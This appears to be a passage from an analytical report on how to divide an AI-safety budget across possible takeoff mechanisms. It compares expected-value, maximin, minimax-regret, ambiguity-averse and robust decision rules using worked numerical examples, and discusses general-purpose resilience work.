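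The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of the outcome if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that the allocator needs this number only if every argument fails. Two models that share an assumption about research taste give less protection than one model and separate evidence, such as results from experiments that use little compute.

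If the forecast's structure is wrong, takeoff might also follow a mechanism that nobody has listed. The table gives this a 20% chance in that case. The chance that the structure is sound is 0.5, as in the earlier calculation.

| Mechanism | Probability if the structure is sound | Probability if it is not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software feedback loop | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Physical scale-up | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
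| Gradual diffusion | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Something unlisted | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If none of the three kinds of work helps under the unlisted mechanism, the split with logarithmic returns becomes 70, 22 and 7. Laboratory work gains because the unlisted mechanism's probability came entirely from the other two mechanisms. If each of the three had instead lost a tenth of its own probability, the split would have stayed at 65, 26 and 9. Under this rule, a mechanism that no available work can address affects the split only by changing the relative probabilities of the other mechanisms.

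The unlisted mechanism matters more if some of the work would still be useful under it. Incident reporting, for example, might help governments notice a danger that nobody had predicted. If adoption safeguards also had a leverage weight of 1 under the unlisted mechanism, their product would rise from 0.16 to 0.26 and the split would be 67, 21 and 12.

### Evidence on the shape of returns

Most of the evidence for logarithmic returns comes from theory and from other fields. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies a general argument about problems of unknown difficulty to AI safety. Someone who doesn't know even roughly how much work a problem needs may think it as likely to take between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000. Each tenfold increase in work then adds the same chance of success, so returns are logarithmic. In a separate essay on such problems,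 Cotton-Barratt argues that beliefs about difficulty should form a smooth and fairly wide curve on a logarithmic scale.

Another essay in the series proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for whole fields with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although it may have other causes. The law could fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones.

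Square-root returns are plausible because AI safety is still a young field, and they would concentrate the budget much more. Economists model such cases with *isoelastic* functions, in which the value of the next unit is proportional to x^(−η) and a higher η means that returns diminish faster. The best split is then proportional to (pL)^(1/η).

| Returns | Split with the loop at 0.5 | Split with the loop at 0.25 |
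|---|---|---|
| Constant (η = 0) | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| η = 0.375 | 92, 8, 0 | 37, 60, 3 |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 85, 14, 2 | 38, 55, 6 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 65, 26, 9 | 38, 46, 15 |
| η = 2 | 50, 32, 18 | 37, 40, 23 |

According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy used the value of 0.375 in 2021 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. For grantmaking in general, Open Philanthropy tended to assume logarithmic returns.

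The same post shows how η depends on the supply of projects. If a funder can spend twice as much by accepting projects half as cost-effective, returns are logarithmic. If η is 0.375, the funder can spend about six times as much. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still favours the logarithmic model for the difficulty of research breakthroughs. But a funder may face a different curve, because there could be a great many mediocre research projects to fund, especially once people know that money is available.

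Returns can also appear to diminish faster for one organisation than they do for a donor. A charity may be unable to expand its main programme this year, but it can save money for next year or hire people who will let it grow. The Centre for Effective Altruism adds that donors rarely know exactly where an organisation's limit lies. Averaged over the possible limits, expected returns fall gradually even if actual returns drop sharply at the true limit.

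One of the few pieces of direct evidence from AI safety comes from Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy had added $1.186 million to the institute's 2015 grant round, which funded 37 projects. About eight of them had been below the bar for funding before the extra money arrived. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Returns had apparently not fallen sharply by then, although the review gives no comparable score for the other 29 projects. The field has also grown so much since then that a grant round of this size is weak evidence of what another $100 million would achieve today.

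Formal models of AI safety spending have to assume how safety progress grows with spending. In Gan's model of compute allocation, half of the usual progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up safety progress by only about a fifth. Gan sets the overall productivity of safety work so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan took those percentages from an AI Futures Project example and used no data on safety research in the fit.

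Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead tries a wide range of values for how effective spending is. In this model, only part of the risk can be removed, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate anywhere from 0% to 99% of that part. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those with a low risk and ineffective spending.

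In Jones's model, each unit of spending removes a fixed fraction of the removable risk that remains. If every 20 units removes half of what is left in the running example, the split would be about 62, 35 and 3. Laboratory work gets a little over 60 units under both this curve and the logarithm, even though the two are fairly different. Square-root returns would raise its share to 85 units. An allocator could reasonably start from the logarithmic split and check whether square-root returns would change any large grant.

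### The Global Priorities Project's attempt

In 2015, the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed to do this kind of calculation with real estimates. The Future of Life Institute published the proposal's abstract. The researchers planned to use existing forecasts of AI dates and ask experts for other numbers. They would also study how well people had predicted what would help with coming challenges, in order to measure "near-sightedness", the tendency to do more useful work on problems that are close. They would then combine all of this into a single probability distribution over scenarios.

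Cotton-Barratt's report from the same year contains a much simpler model of the same trade-off. It compares work for human-level AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years) with work for human-level AI that arrives "later" (in the 50 years after that). Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs.

| Input | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of soon, relative to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
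| Relevance of today's work to soon, relative to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources that later will receive, relative to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done on later, relative to soon | 1 to 10 | 3 |

If today's work doesn't affect how much others do, extra work on the "soon" scenario is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, times as much as extra work on the "later" scenario. Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The ratio then falls to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on "later" worth about one and a half times as much as work on "soon". Cotton-Barratt meant the two versions to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

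The inputs are even less certain than these results suggest. Multiplying the lowest estimates for the first version gives a ratio of 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one researcher's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and took this as a reason to work harder on the estimates. The probabilities have since changed a lot. "Soon" meant up to 2035. In November 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the other medians are unchanged, work on the "soon" scenario has the higher expected value in both versions once that scenario is more than a third as likely as the "later" one.

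The larger project seems to have produced useful pieces but no complete model. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $119,670 out of the $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Kumar reports that after a one-day workshop in Oxford, Cotton-Barratt wanted the model to separate scenarios in which a single actor gains a decisive advantage from those in which nobody does. Cotton-Barratt also helped write three outlines of research topics, including one on the risks from different takeoff speeds. A colleague, Max Dalton, built a mathematical model of how money and staff turn into progress on safety. It worked best for technical research, because the effects of strategy research were hard to quantify. Kumar mentions no joint probability distribution or final recommendations for dividing a budget.

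The Global Priorities Project merged into the management structure of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as MacAskill announced in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*. Open Philanthropy's review of the grant round also covered the round's six policy and strategy projects, without naming them. The reviewers thought Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded these projects directly, but they had not studied them in depth and had little confidence in that judgement.

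## Rules for when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Splitting resources by expected value requires a probability for each takeoff mechanism, and some decision theorists doubt that anyone in the allocator's position can supply one. Takeoff forecasters disagree about which equations to use, and there are no past takeoffs to test them against.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes two reasons why data can leave a question open. One is statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. The other is an identification problem, which remains however large the sample is, because several theories fit all the data of that kind anyone could collect. Predicting takeoff involves both problems. Another year of measurements would show more precisely how much AI speeds up research today. But until AI does the research without people,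 those measurements may be about equally consistent with a feedback loop that keeps accelerating and one that soon stalls for lack of chips.

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls the habit of settling such questions by picking one theory "incredible certitude". He recommends considering every credible theory and, if there is no credible way to assign probabilities to them, using a decision rule that doesn't need probabilities. Planners call this situation *deep uncertainty*. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes an encyclopedia of operations research that defines it as a situation in which people can list several plausible alternatives but cannot rank them by likelihood, or know only that they do not know.

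The running example has three mechanisms, and a split is worth L ln x under the mechanism that occurs, where L is the leverage weight and x is the number of units spent on the matching work. All the rules below reject *dominated* choices. A choice is dominated if another does at least as well under every mechanism and better under at least one. Leaving part of the budget unspent is dominated. But if two different splits both spend all 100 units, each does better than the other under some mechanism, and the rules resolve this trade-off differently.

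### Maximin

*Maximin*, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the choice with the best worst case. If w(c, s) is the value of choice c in state s, the rule is

max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)].

The worst case is as good as possible when the split is worth the same under all three mechanisms. If the split were worth less under one mechanism than under the others, moving a little money to that mechanism would improve the worst case. So 3 ln x₁ = 2 ln x₂ = ln x₃, which means x₁³ = x₂² = x₃. The amounts that satisfy this and sum to 100 are about 4, 9 and 86.

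The maximin split is worth 4.5 whichever mechanism occurs. The expected-value split of 65, 26 and 9 is worth 12.5 under the software feedback loop, 6.5 under physical scale-up and 2.2 under gradual diffusion. The maximin split is therefore worth 8 points less under the loop and 2.3 points more under gradual diffusion.

Maximin gives the most money to the work with the lowest leverage weight. Here that is adoption safeguards, so it takes a lot of money to bring gradual diffusion up to the level of the other two mechanisms. If the safeguards' weight fell from 1 to 0.5, maximin would raise their share from 86 units to 95.

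The maximin split also depends on where zero is set on the scale of value. Counting the same budget as 1,000 smaller units adds a constant to the value under each mechanism. The constant is larger where leverage is higher, so the split changes to 1%, 3% and 96% even though nothing about the world has changed.

A defender of maximin could reply that the rule should apply to the whole outcome, including the danger that exists before anyone spends money. Suppose that one unit of suitable work would leave the outcome at −20 under the loop, −10 under physical scale-up and 0 under gradual diffusion. Maximin then puts about 94 units into laboratory work, 6 into compute and treaty work, and almost nothing into adoption safeguards. This split fits the idea of guarding against the worst case much better. But the allocator now has to estimate how bad each mechanism would be in absolute terms, which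 may be as hard as estimating the probabilities.

### Minimax regret

*Regret* is the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best choice would have achieved, had the mechanism been known. *Minimax regret* picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest:

min over c of {max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]},

where d stands for any available choice. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) traces the rule to Wald, Leonard Savage and Manski. Gan applies it to an AI company's computing power.

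An allocator who knew the mechanism would spend all 100 units on the matching work. Regret under each mechanism is therefore L ln 100 − L ln x, or L ln(100/x). The largest regret is as small as possible when all three are equal:

3 ln(100/x₁) = 2 ln(100/x₂) = ln(100/x₃) = R.

This gives x₁ = 100e^(−R/3), x₂ = 100e^(−R/2) and x₃ = 100e^(−R). They add up to 100 when R is about 2.03, which makes the split 51, 36 and 13. By comparison, the largest regret is 2.7 for the expected-value split and 9.4 for the maximin split.

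Fixed differences in how dangerous the mechanisms are do not affect this result. If every outcome under the loop is 20 points worse, the best outcome under the loop is too, so the gap between each outcome and the best one stays the same. These fixed differences do not affect comparisons of expected value either.

*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) gives the main argument for the minimax-regret rule, which is that a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every state on the list. In the running example, no split is close to the best under every mechanism. Even the minimax-regret split gets only 2.6 of a possible 4.6 under gradual diffusion, because money spent on one kind of work does nothing under the other mechanisms.

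Minimax regret spreads the budget even when returns are constant. Manski gives a formula for dividing a population between two treatments, A and B, whose average results are known only to lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. The share that should get B is

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

Suppose the allocator considers only the loop and physical scale-up. A unit of laboratory work is worth either 3 or 0, and a unit of compute and treaty work is worth either 2 or 0. Compute and treaty work then gets 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, and laboratory work gets the other 60%. Adding gradual diffusion back doesn't change these shares, so the third category of work gets nothing. Maximizing expected value with constant returns would put everything into laboratory work.

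*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) compares mixing two options with having to choose one. Let M_A be the most by which option A could outperform option B, and M_B the most by which B could outperform A. The mixture has a maximum regret of M_A × M_B/(M_A + M_B), while the forced choice has a maximum regret equal to the smaller of M_A and M_B. In the example, that is 1.2 per unit for the mixture and 2 for the forced choice. A foundation can usually mix options, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty often cannot.

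### Minimax regret in climate policy

Climate economists face a similar problem, because they have several credible climate models and cannot tell from past data which will predict best. They also disagree about the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) combines six climate models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%, which gives 42 possible states of the world. It then compares 43 policies, consisting of the optimal policy for each state and one policy with no emission cuts.

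The table gives results for their middle assumptions about the costs of cuts and of warming. Regret is a percentage of the present value of future world output.

| Policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Best policy based on a 1% discount rate | 0.36 |
| Best policy based on 2% | 0.27 |
| Best policy based on 3% | 0.78 |
| Best policy based on 7% | 4.7 |
| No cuts | 44.2 |

The rule chose a 2% policy under all nine combinations of cost assumptions that DeCanio and colleagues tried. In seven of the nine, warming peaked below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model was right. In the worst case it reached 2.7°C.

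Low discount rates are the better choice because the possible mistakes differ so much in size. If 7% is the right rate, making no emissions cuts costs at most about 0.1% of output. If 1% is right, making no cuts costs between 17% and 44%, depending on the climate model. An allocator who thinks that neglecting a software feedback loop would do far more harm than neglecting gradual diffusion is in a similar position.

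The result also depends on the list of rates. DeCanio and colleagues started their list at 1% because their equations have no solution at zero. If the 1% rate were removed from their table of regrets, one of the 3% policies would have a maximum regret of 0.13, about half that of the 2% policy they chose. Minimax regret doesn't require people to agree on how likely a 1% rate is to be right, but they still have to decide whether to include it, and that decision changes the policy.

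### Ambiguity aversion

Many people would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. In an example based on Daniel Ellsberg's work, event A has a probability of 1/3, and events B and C share the other 2/3 in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on A to a bet on B, which suggests that they think A is more likely. But they also prefer a bet on "B or C" to a bet on "A or C", which suggests that they think B is more likely, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

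Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, represent it with two layers of averaging. The decision-maker first calculates the expected value of a choice under each probability model, and then averages a transformed version of these values:

V(c) = Σ μ_m φ(E_m[w(c)]).

Here μ_m is the weight on model m, E_m is the expected value under that model, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, the rule reduces to ordinary expected value. If φ is concave, a drop in expected value under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another. A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a higher α means a stronger aversion to ambiguity.

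The allocator in the example has two such models. The probabilities are 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14 if the leading forecast's structure is sound, and 0.35, 0.39 and 0.26 if it is not. With equal weight on each model, the usual split is 65, 26 and 9. That split is worth 9.8 under the first model and 7.5 under the second, so an ambiguity-averse allocator gives the second model extra weight. With α at 0.5, the split becomes 58, 31 and 10. As α grows without limit, the split approaches 50, 37 and 12, which is best for someone who considers only the less favourable model.

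Aversion to ambiguity can also push the budget towards laboratory work, so a foundation told only to be cautious about uncertain forecasts would not know which way to move its money. With the starting points of −20, −10 and 0, the outcome is worse when the loop is likely, so the extra weight goes to the first model instead. With α at 0.5, the split is then 71, 22 and 7.

This approach has the advantage of separating beliefs from attitudes. Two trustees could agree on both models and the weight on each, and still want different splits because one has a higher α. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that maximin over a set of models makes beliefs and attitudes hard to tell apart, since a larger set could reflect either less information or more caution.

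### Guarding against errors in a trusted model

The rule for ambiguity aversion still assumes that one of the listed models is right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, assume instead that every listed model is a simplification and that none of them is exactly true. The decision-maker keeps a trusted model but also considers alternatives close to it that have no theory behind them. For a single trusted model q, one version of the rule is

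V(c) = min over p of {E_p[w(c)] + λR(p‖q)}, where R(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

An imaginary opponent changes the probabilities from q to p to make the choice look as bad as possible. The *relative entropy* R measures how far p is from q, and the opponent incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of R. A high λ keeps p close to the trusted model q, so the result is nearly the same as expected value. A low λ lets the opponent choose almost any p, and in the running example the result approaches maximin.

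| λ | Split when the trusted model is 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 65, 26, 9 |
| 10 | 51, 33, 17 |
| 1 | 13, 23, 64 |
| Near 0 | 4, 9, 86 |

With λ at 10, the most damaging nearby model gives each mechanism a probability of about a third. The resulting split of resources is close to the minimax-regret split, though the reasoning is quite different.

This rule suits an allocator who thinks the AI Futures Model is roughly right but knows that earlier versions left out the time needed for training runs. The allocator can still use the forecast without describing each possible omission. But λ expresses how much the allocator fears being wrong, so the allocator cannot estimate it directly from data about AI. Like maximin, the rule also depends on where zero is set.

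### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed *robust decision making* around 2000. Analysts simulate a plan in a large number of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then improve the plan and search again. Lempert and colleagues intend the method to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs that people can discuss, and they do not claim that it identifies the best plan.

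Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked when governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon. Robalino and Lempert simulated many different energy users and selected 1,611 plausible combinations of parameters. They varied the five parameters that mattered most and calculated the regret of each policy. Taxes combined with subsidies could beat taxes alone if users had different preferences and either learned about technologies by adopting them or benefited from large increasing returns. The last step of the method is to search the full range of parameters for cases that contradict the result.

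The table shows a small version of this search for the running example, varying the loop's probability and leverage weight. The other two weights stay at 2 and 1, and the corresponding probabilities stay in a ratio of three to two. A plan counts as failing here if it does as much harm as cutting a well-divided budget by more than 10%.

| Plan | Passes with loop leverage of 3 if the loop's probability is | Passes with loop leverage of 1 if it is |
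|---|---|---|
| 65, 26, 9 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.90 |
| 51, 36, 13 | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.81 |

The expected-value plan is safe against fairly large errors in the probability if the leverage weight of 3 is right. If the weight should be 1, the plan fails even at the allocator's own probability of 0.5. This suggests the allocator should spend more time checking the leverage weight before refining the probability.

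Lempert and colleagues generally recommend plans that do well enough in a wide range of futures, a standard called *robust satisficing*. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measuring the width of that range may reintroduce probabilities, though they think this concern may be answerable. In the table, for example, if every probability of the loop counts equally, the expected-value plan passes more often with a leverage of 3, and the other plan passes more often with a leverage of 1. Over both columns, they are almost tied. The allocator has to decide which futures deserve more attention before calling either plan more robust.

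*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI governance. Mengesha argues that planning around a single forecast leads to gridlock, when people cannot agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence. Stress tests are probably more useful against gridlock than against overconfidence, because two forecasters can agree on which conditions would make a plan fail without agreeing on how likely those conditions are.

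### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in each scenario, so adding an option that nobody would pick can change the result. Suppose a foundation's board is choosing between two finished plans, and staff add a third that puts most of the money into compute and treaty work. Even if the board would never choose the third plan, adding it can reverse the ranking of the first two.

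| Plan | Value under loop, scale-up, diffusion | Largest regret with two plans | Largest regret with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, 26, 9 | 12.5, 6.5, 2.2 | 0.65 | 2.25 |
| 51, 36, 13 | 11.8, 7.2, 2.6 | 0.73 | 1.60 |
| 10, 80, 10 | 6.9, 8.8, 2.3 | not offered | 5.62 |

The board picks the first plan when there are only two, but switches to the second when a third is added. The third plan has by far the highest regret, but it raises the best result available under physical scale-up, where the first plan does badly. Staff who preferred the second plan could therefore get it chosen by adding a third plan they didn't want.

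Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, reject the general principle behind such objections. They want rules that help people make the choice in front of them, and they do not regard consistency across hypothetical choices as valuable in itself. This defence is reasonable when the set of options is fixed, as it is when an allocator can choose any division of 100 units. It is weaker when someone with an interest in the result chooses which options are listed, but a board could protect itself by insisting on considering every feasible split.

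### Mechanisms missing from the list

Maximin and minimax regret require a list of possible takeoff mechanisms but no probabilities. A far-fetched mechanism on the list can therefore affect the allocation as much as a likely one, and any mechanism left off the list is ignored.

Dominitz and Manski let a state be partly on the list by giving it a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, which measures how firmly it belongs there. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1, so the allocator can change one without changing the rest. Weighted minimax regret multiplies each regret by its state's weight, then selects the split whose largest weighted regret is smallest. If gradual diffusion has a weight of 0.5 and the other mechanisms have a weight of 1, the split changes from 51, 36 and 13 to 56, 41 and 3.

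The same weights do not work well with maximin. When all values are positive, multiplying one by a small weight lowers it, so a mechanism that barely belongs on the list has more influence on the choice. A mechanism with a weight of zero gives every choice the same worst value, so maximin cannot rank them. A weighted average avoids these problems, but dividing the weights by their total turns them into ordinary probabilities, so the rule is expected value again.

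Dominitz and Manski also allow for an unlisted state. Nobody can say what each choice would be worth in it, but the decision-maker may be able to set limits on the difference between two choices. In the board's case, suppose an unlisted mechanism could make the second plan up to 2 points better than the first, perhaps because the second plan gives more money to incident reporting, and could never make it worse. The second plan's largest regret is 0.73, so the board should switch to it if the unlisted mechanism's weight is at least 0.73/2, or about 0.36. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find even this one weight hard to choose, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can use the method.

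### What a defender of expected value answers

A defender of expected value can point out that every split in this section maximizes expected value for some set of probabilities. If returns are logarithmic, dividing each share by its leverage weight and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives those probabilities. The table also shows the loss from each split, measured as the budget cut that would do the same harm if the budget were divided well.

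| Rule | Split | Probabilities that would justify it | Loss if the loop is at 0.5 | Loss if the loop is at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 65, 26, 9 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0% | 14% |
| Ambiguity aversion, α = 0.5 | 58, 31, 10 | 0.43, 0.34, 0.23 | 1% | 8% |
| Misspecification, λ = 10 | 51, 33, 17 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 5% | 4% |
| Minimax regret | 51, 36, 13 | 0.35, 0.38, 0.27 | 4% | 3% |
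| Maximin | 4, 9, 86 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.93 | 84% | 73% |

An allocator who uses maximin spends as if they were 93% sure of gradual diffusion. A defender of expected value would say that if a choice implies probabilities anyway, they should come from evidence about AI. Under maximin and minimax regret, the implied probabilities come from the leverage weights, which are at least as disputed.

The defender can also say that the allocator's 0.5 already averages over possible errors in the forecast's structure, and that diminishing returns are reason enough to spread the money, even without a special aversion to uncertainty.

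Manski would answer that this average is only as credible as the even odds used to compute it, and nobody has a track record from which to estimate those odds. The table gives this answer some support. Minimax regret loses 3% or 4%, depending on which of the two probabilities is right, while the expected-value split loses nothing in one case and 14% in the other. An allocator might well accept a 4% loss to avoid risking a 14% loss from a bad estimate.

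But minimax regret provides this insurance by ignoring evidence, and the loss can become large. If new results raised the probability of the loop to 0.9, the rule would still give a split of 51, 36 and 13, and the loss would be 37%.

A compromise is to use a range of probabilities, which is called *imprecise probability* or *robust Bayes*. Suppose the evidence supports only a range of 0.25 to 0.65 for the loop's probability. For each probability in the range, the allocator can calculate how far a split's expected value falls short of the best split's. The split with the smallest maximum shortfall is about 60, 30 and 10. It loses less than 1% if the loop's probability is 0.5 and at most about 9% anywhere in the range. The allocator can also use new evidence to narrow the range. Experts may still disagree about where the range should end, but they don't have to agree on a single probability.

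## Work that helps whichever mechanism holds

The probabilities matter so much in the running example because each kind of work helps under only one mechanism. An allocator can rely less on them by funding *general-purpose work*, safety work that does some good under every mechanism considered. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether AI improves through a software feedback loop or through more chips. However, general-purpose work usually does less good under any one mechanism than work designed for that mechanism.

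### When general-purpose work is worth buying

Suppose a unit of general-purpose work does as much good as a fraction q of a unit of specialised work, and q is the same under all three mechanisms. If the allocator buys y units of it, the split is worth

p₁L₁g(x₁ + qy) + p₂L₂g(x₂ + qy) + p₃L₃g(x₃ + qy), where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + y = 100.

At the best specialised split of 65, 26 and 9, one more unit of any of the three kinds of work has an expected value of about 0.023. A unit of general-purpose work adds the equivalent of q specialised units under each mechanism, so it is worth 3q × 0.023. This is more than another specialised unit is worth when q is above one third. With n mechanisms, the threshold is 1/n.

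The probabilities and leverage weights do not affect the threshold because the split already reflects them. It is also one third under maximin and minimax regret. Buying y units of general-purpose work changes the total useful work, summed over the three mechanisms, from 100 to 100 + (3q − 1)y. If q is above one third, the total grows, so the allocator can do better under every mechanism at once.

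The table shows how much general-purpose work to buy when returns are logarithmic. The last column shows how much a purely specialised budget would have to grow to do the same good.

| q | General-purpose | Laboratory | Compute and treaty | Adoption safeguards | Equivalent budget increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third or less | 0 | 65 | 26 | 9 | None |
| 0.35 | 29 | 55 | 16 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 43 | 48 | 9 | 0 | 6% |
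| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62% |

Just above the threshold, the allocator switches from buying no general-purpose work to buying about 26 units, but gains very little from the switch. A small mistake about q also does little harm. Buying 29 units when q is really 0.3 does as much harm as a 3% budget cut. The larger purchases in the table are less realistic, because they assume that q stays the same however much the allocator buys. In practice, the best general-purpose projects would run out.

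If the fraction differs between mechanisms, the work passes the test when its three fractions add up to more than 1. Fractions of 0.2 under the loop, 0.4 under physical scale-up and 0.6 under gradual diffusion are enough, since they total 1.2. A project can be somewhat useful under every mechanism and still fail, for example if it counts for 0.2 under all three.

The threshold changes if the specialised split is not the best one. Suppose the loop's probability should be 0.25, but the allocator still plans to spend 65, 26 and 9. Another unit of laboratory work is then worth 0.0115, compared with 0.0345 for either of the other two kinds of specialised work. General-purpose work beats more laboratory work when q is above 1/7, but beats the other two only when q is above 3/7. An allocator who can correct the split should therefore do that first. A company that can only choose between laboratory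 work and general-purpose work should accept general-purpose work at a much lower q. With constant returns, the best specialised plan puts everything into laboratory work, and general-purpose work beats it only if q is above 1.5/2.3, or about 0.65.

General-purpose work has another advantage if takeoff might follow a mechanism nobody has listed, because nobody will have prepared specialised work for it. In the earlier example, the unlisted mechanism had a probability of 0.10. If it has a leverage weight of 1, general-purpose work helps under it too, and returns follow ln(1 + x), the threshold for the first unit falls to about 0.13. This advantage shrinks quickly as the allocator buys more units, so with q at 0.2 it should buy only about 7.

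### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect gradual diffusion, define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recommend using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report flaws. They also recommend defending against biological attacks by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. These measures help even if the attacker doesn't use AI.

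Kapoor and Narayanan compare resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI away from people who might misuse it. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it. Resilience relies on many separate defences, so one failure does less damage. But it needs legislators, agencies, companies and local services to act together, while a government can restrict AI companies with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is one reason governments have neglected resilience.

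In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of a broad set of defences that also includes alignment. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, so their case for resilience does not depend on AI stalling.

Resilience probably helps most under gradual diffusion, when people have years to find weak points and fix them. There is also more and more of this work to do. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. Under physical scale-up, these operators would get some warning from seeing the construction, though they might still wait for an accident before spending money on resilience.

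A software feedback loop is harder to prepare for. Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If the loop made progress ten times as fast, a three-month gap would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Attackers using public models would then be far behind the leading company, but so would hospitals, unless the company shared its best models with them. If the danger came from the company's own AI, ordinary cyber defences might offer very little protection.

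*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, gives governments and firms a selfish reason to pay for resilience. It uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI agents make such systems more complex and act very quickly, so Jackson suggests planning for frequent accidents. A country that recovers well keeps more of AI's benefits and could eventually overtake one that developed advanced AI first.

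If Jackson is right, donors who fund resilience might pay for work that others would do anyway. So far, firms' incentive to do this work seems fairly weak. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Donors could also concentrate on public hospitals and small local agencies, which have little competitive reason to pay for resilience and often lack the staff.

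### Riding out a race between states

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply a similar idea to national security. They worry about an all-out race between governments for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, with each government believing that the first to get it will dominate the others for good. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race or slow AI progress.

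The strategy draws on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

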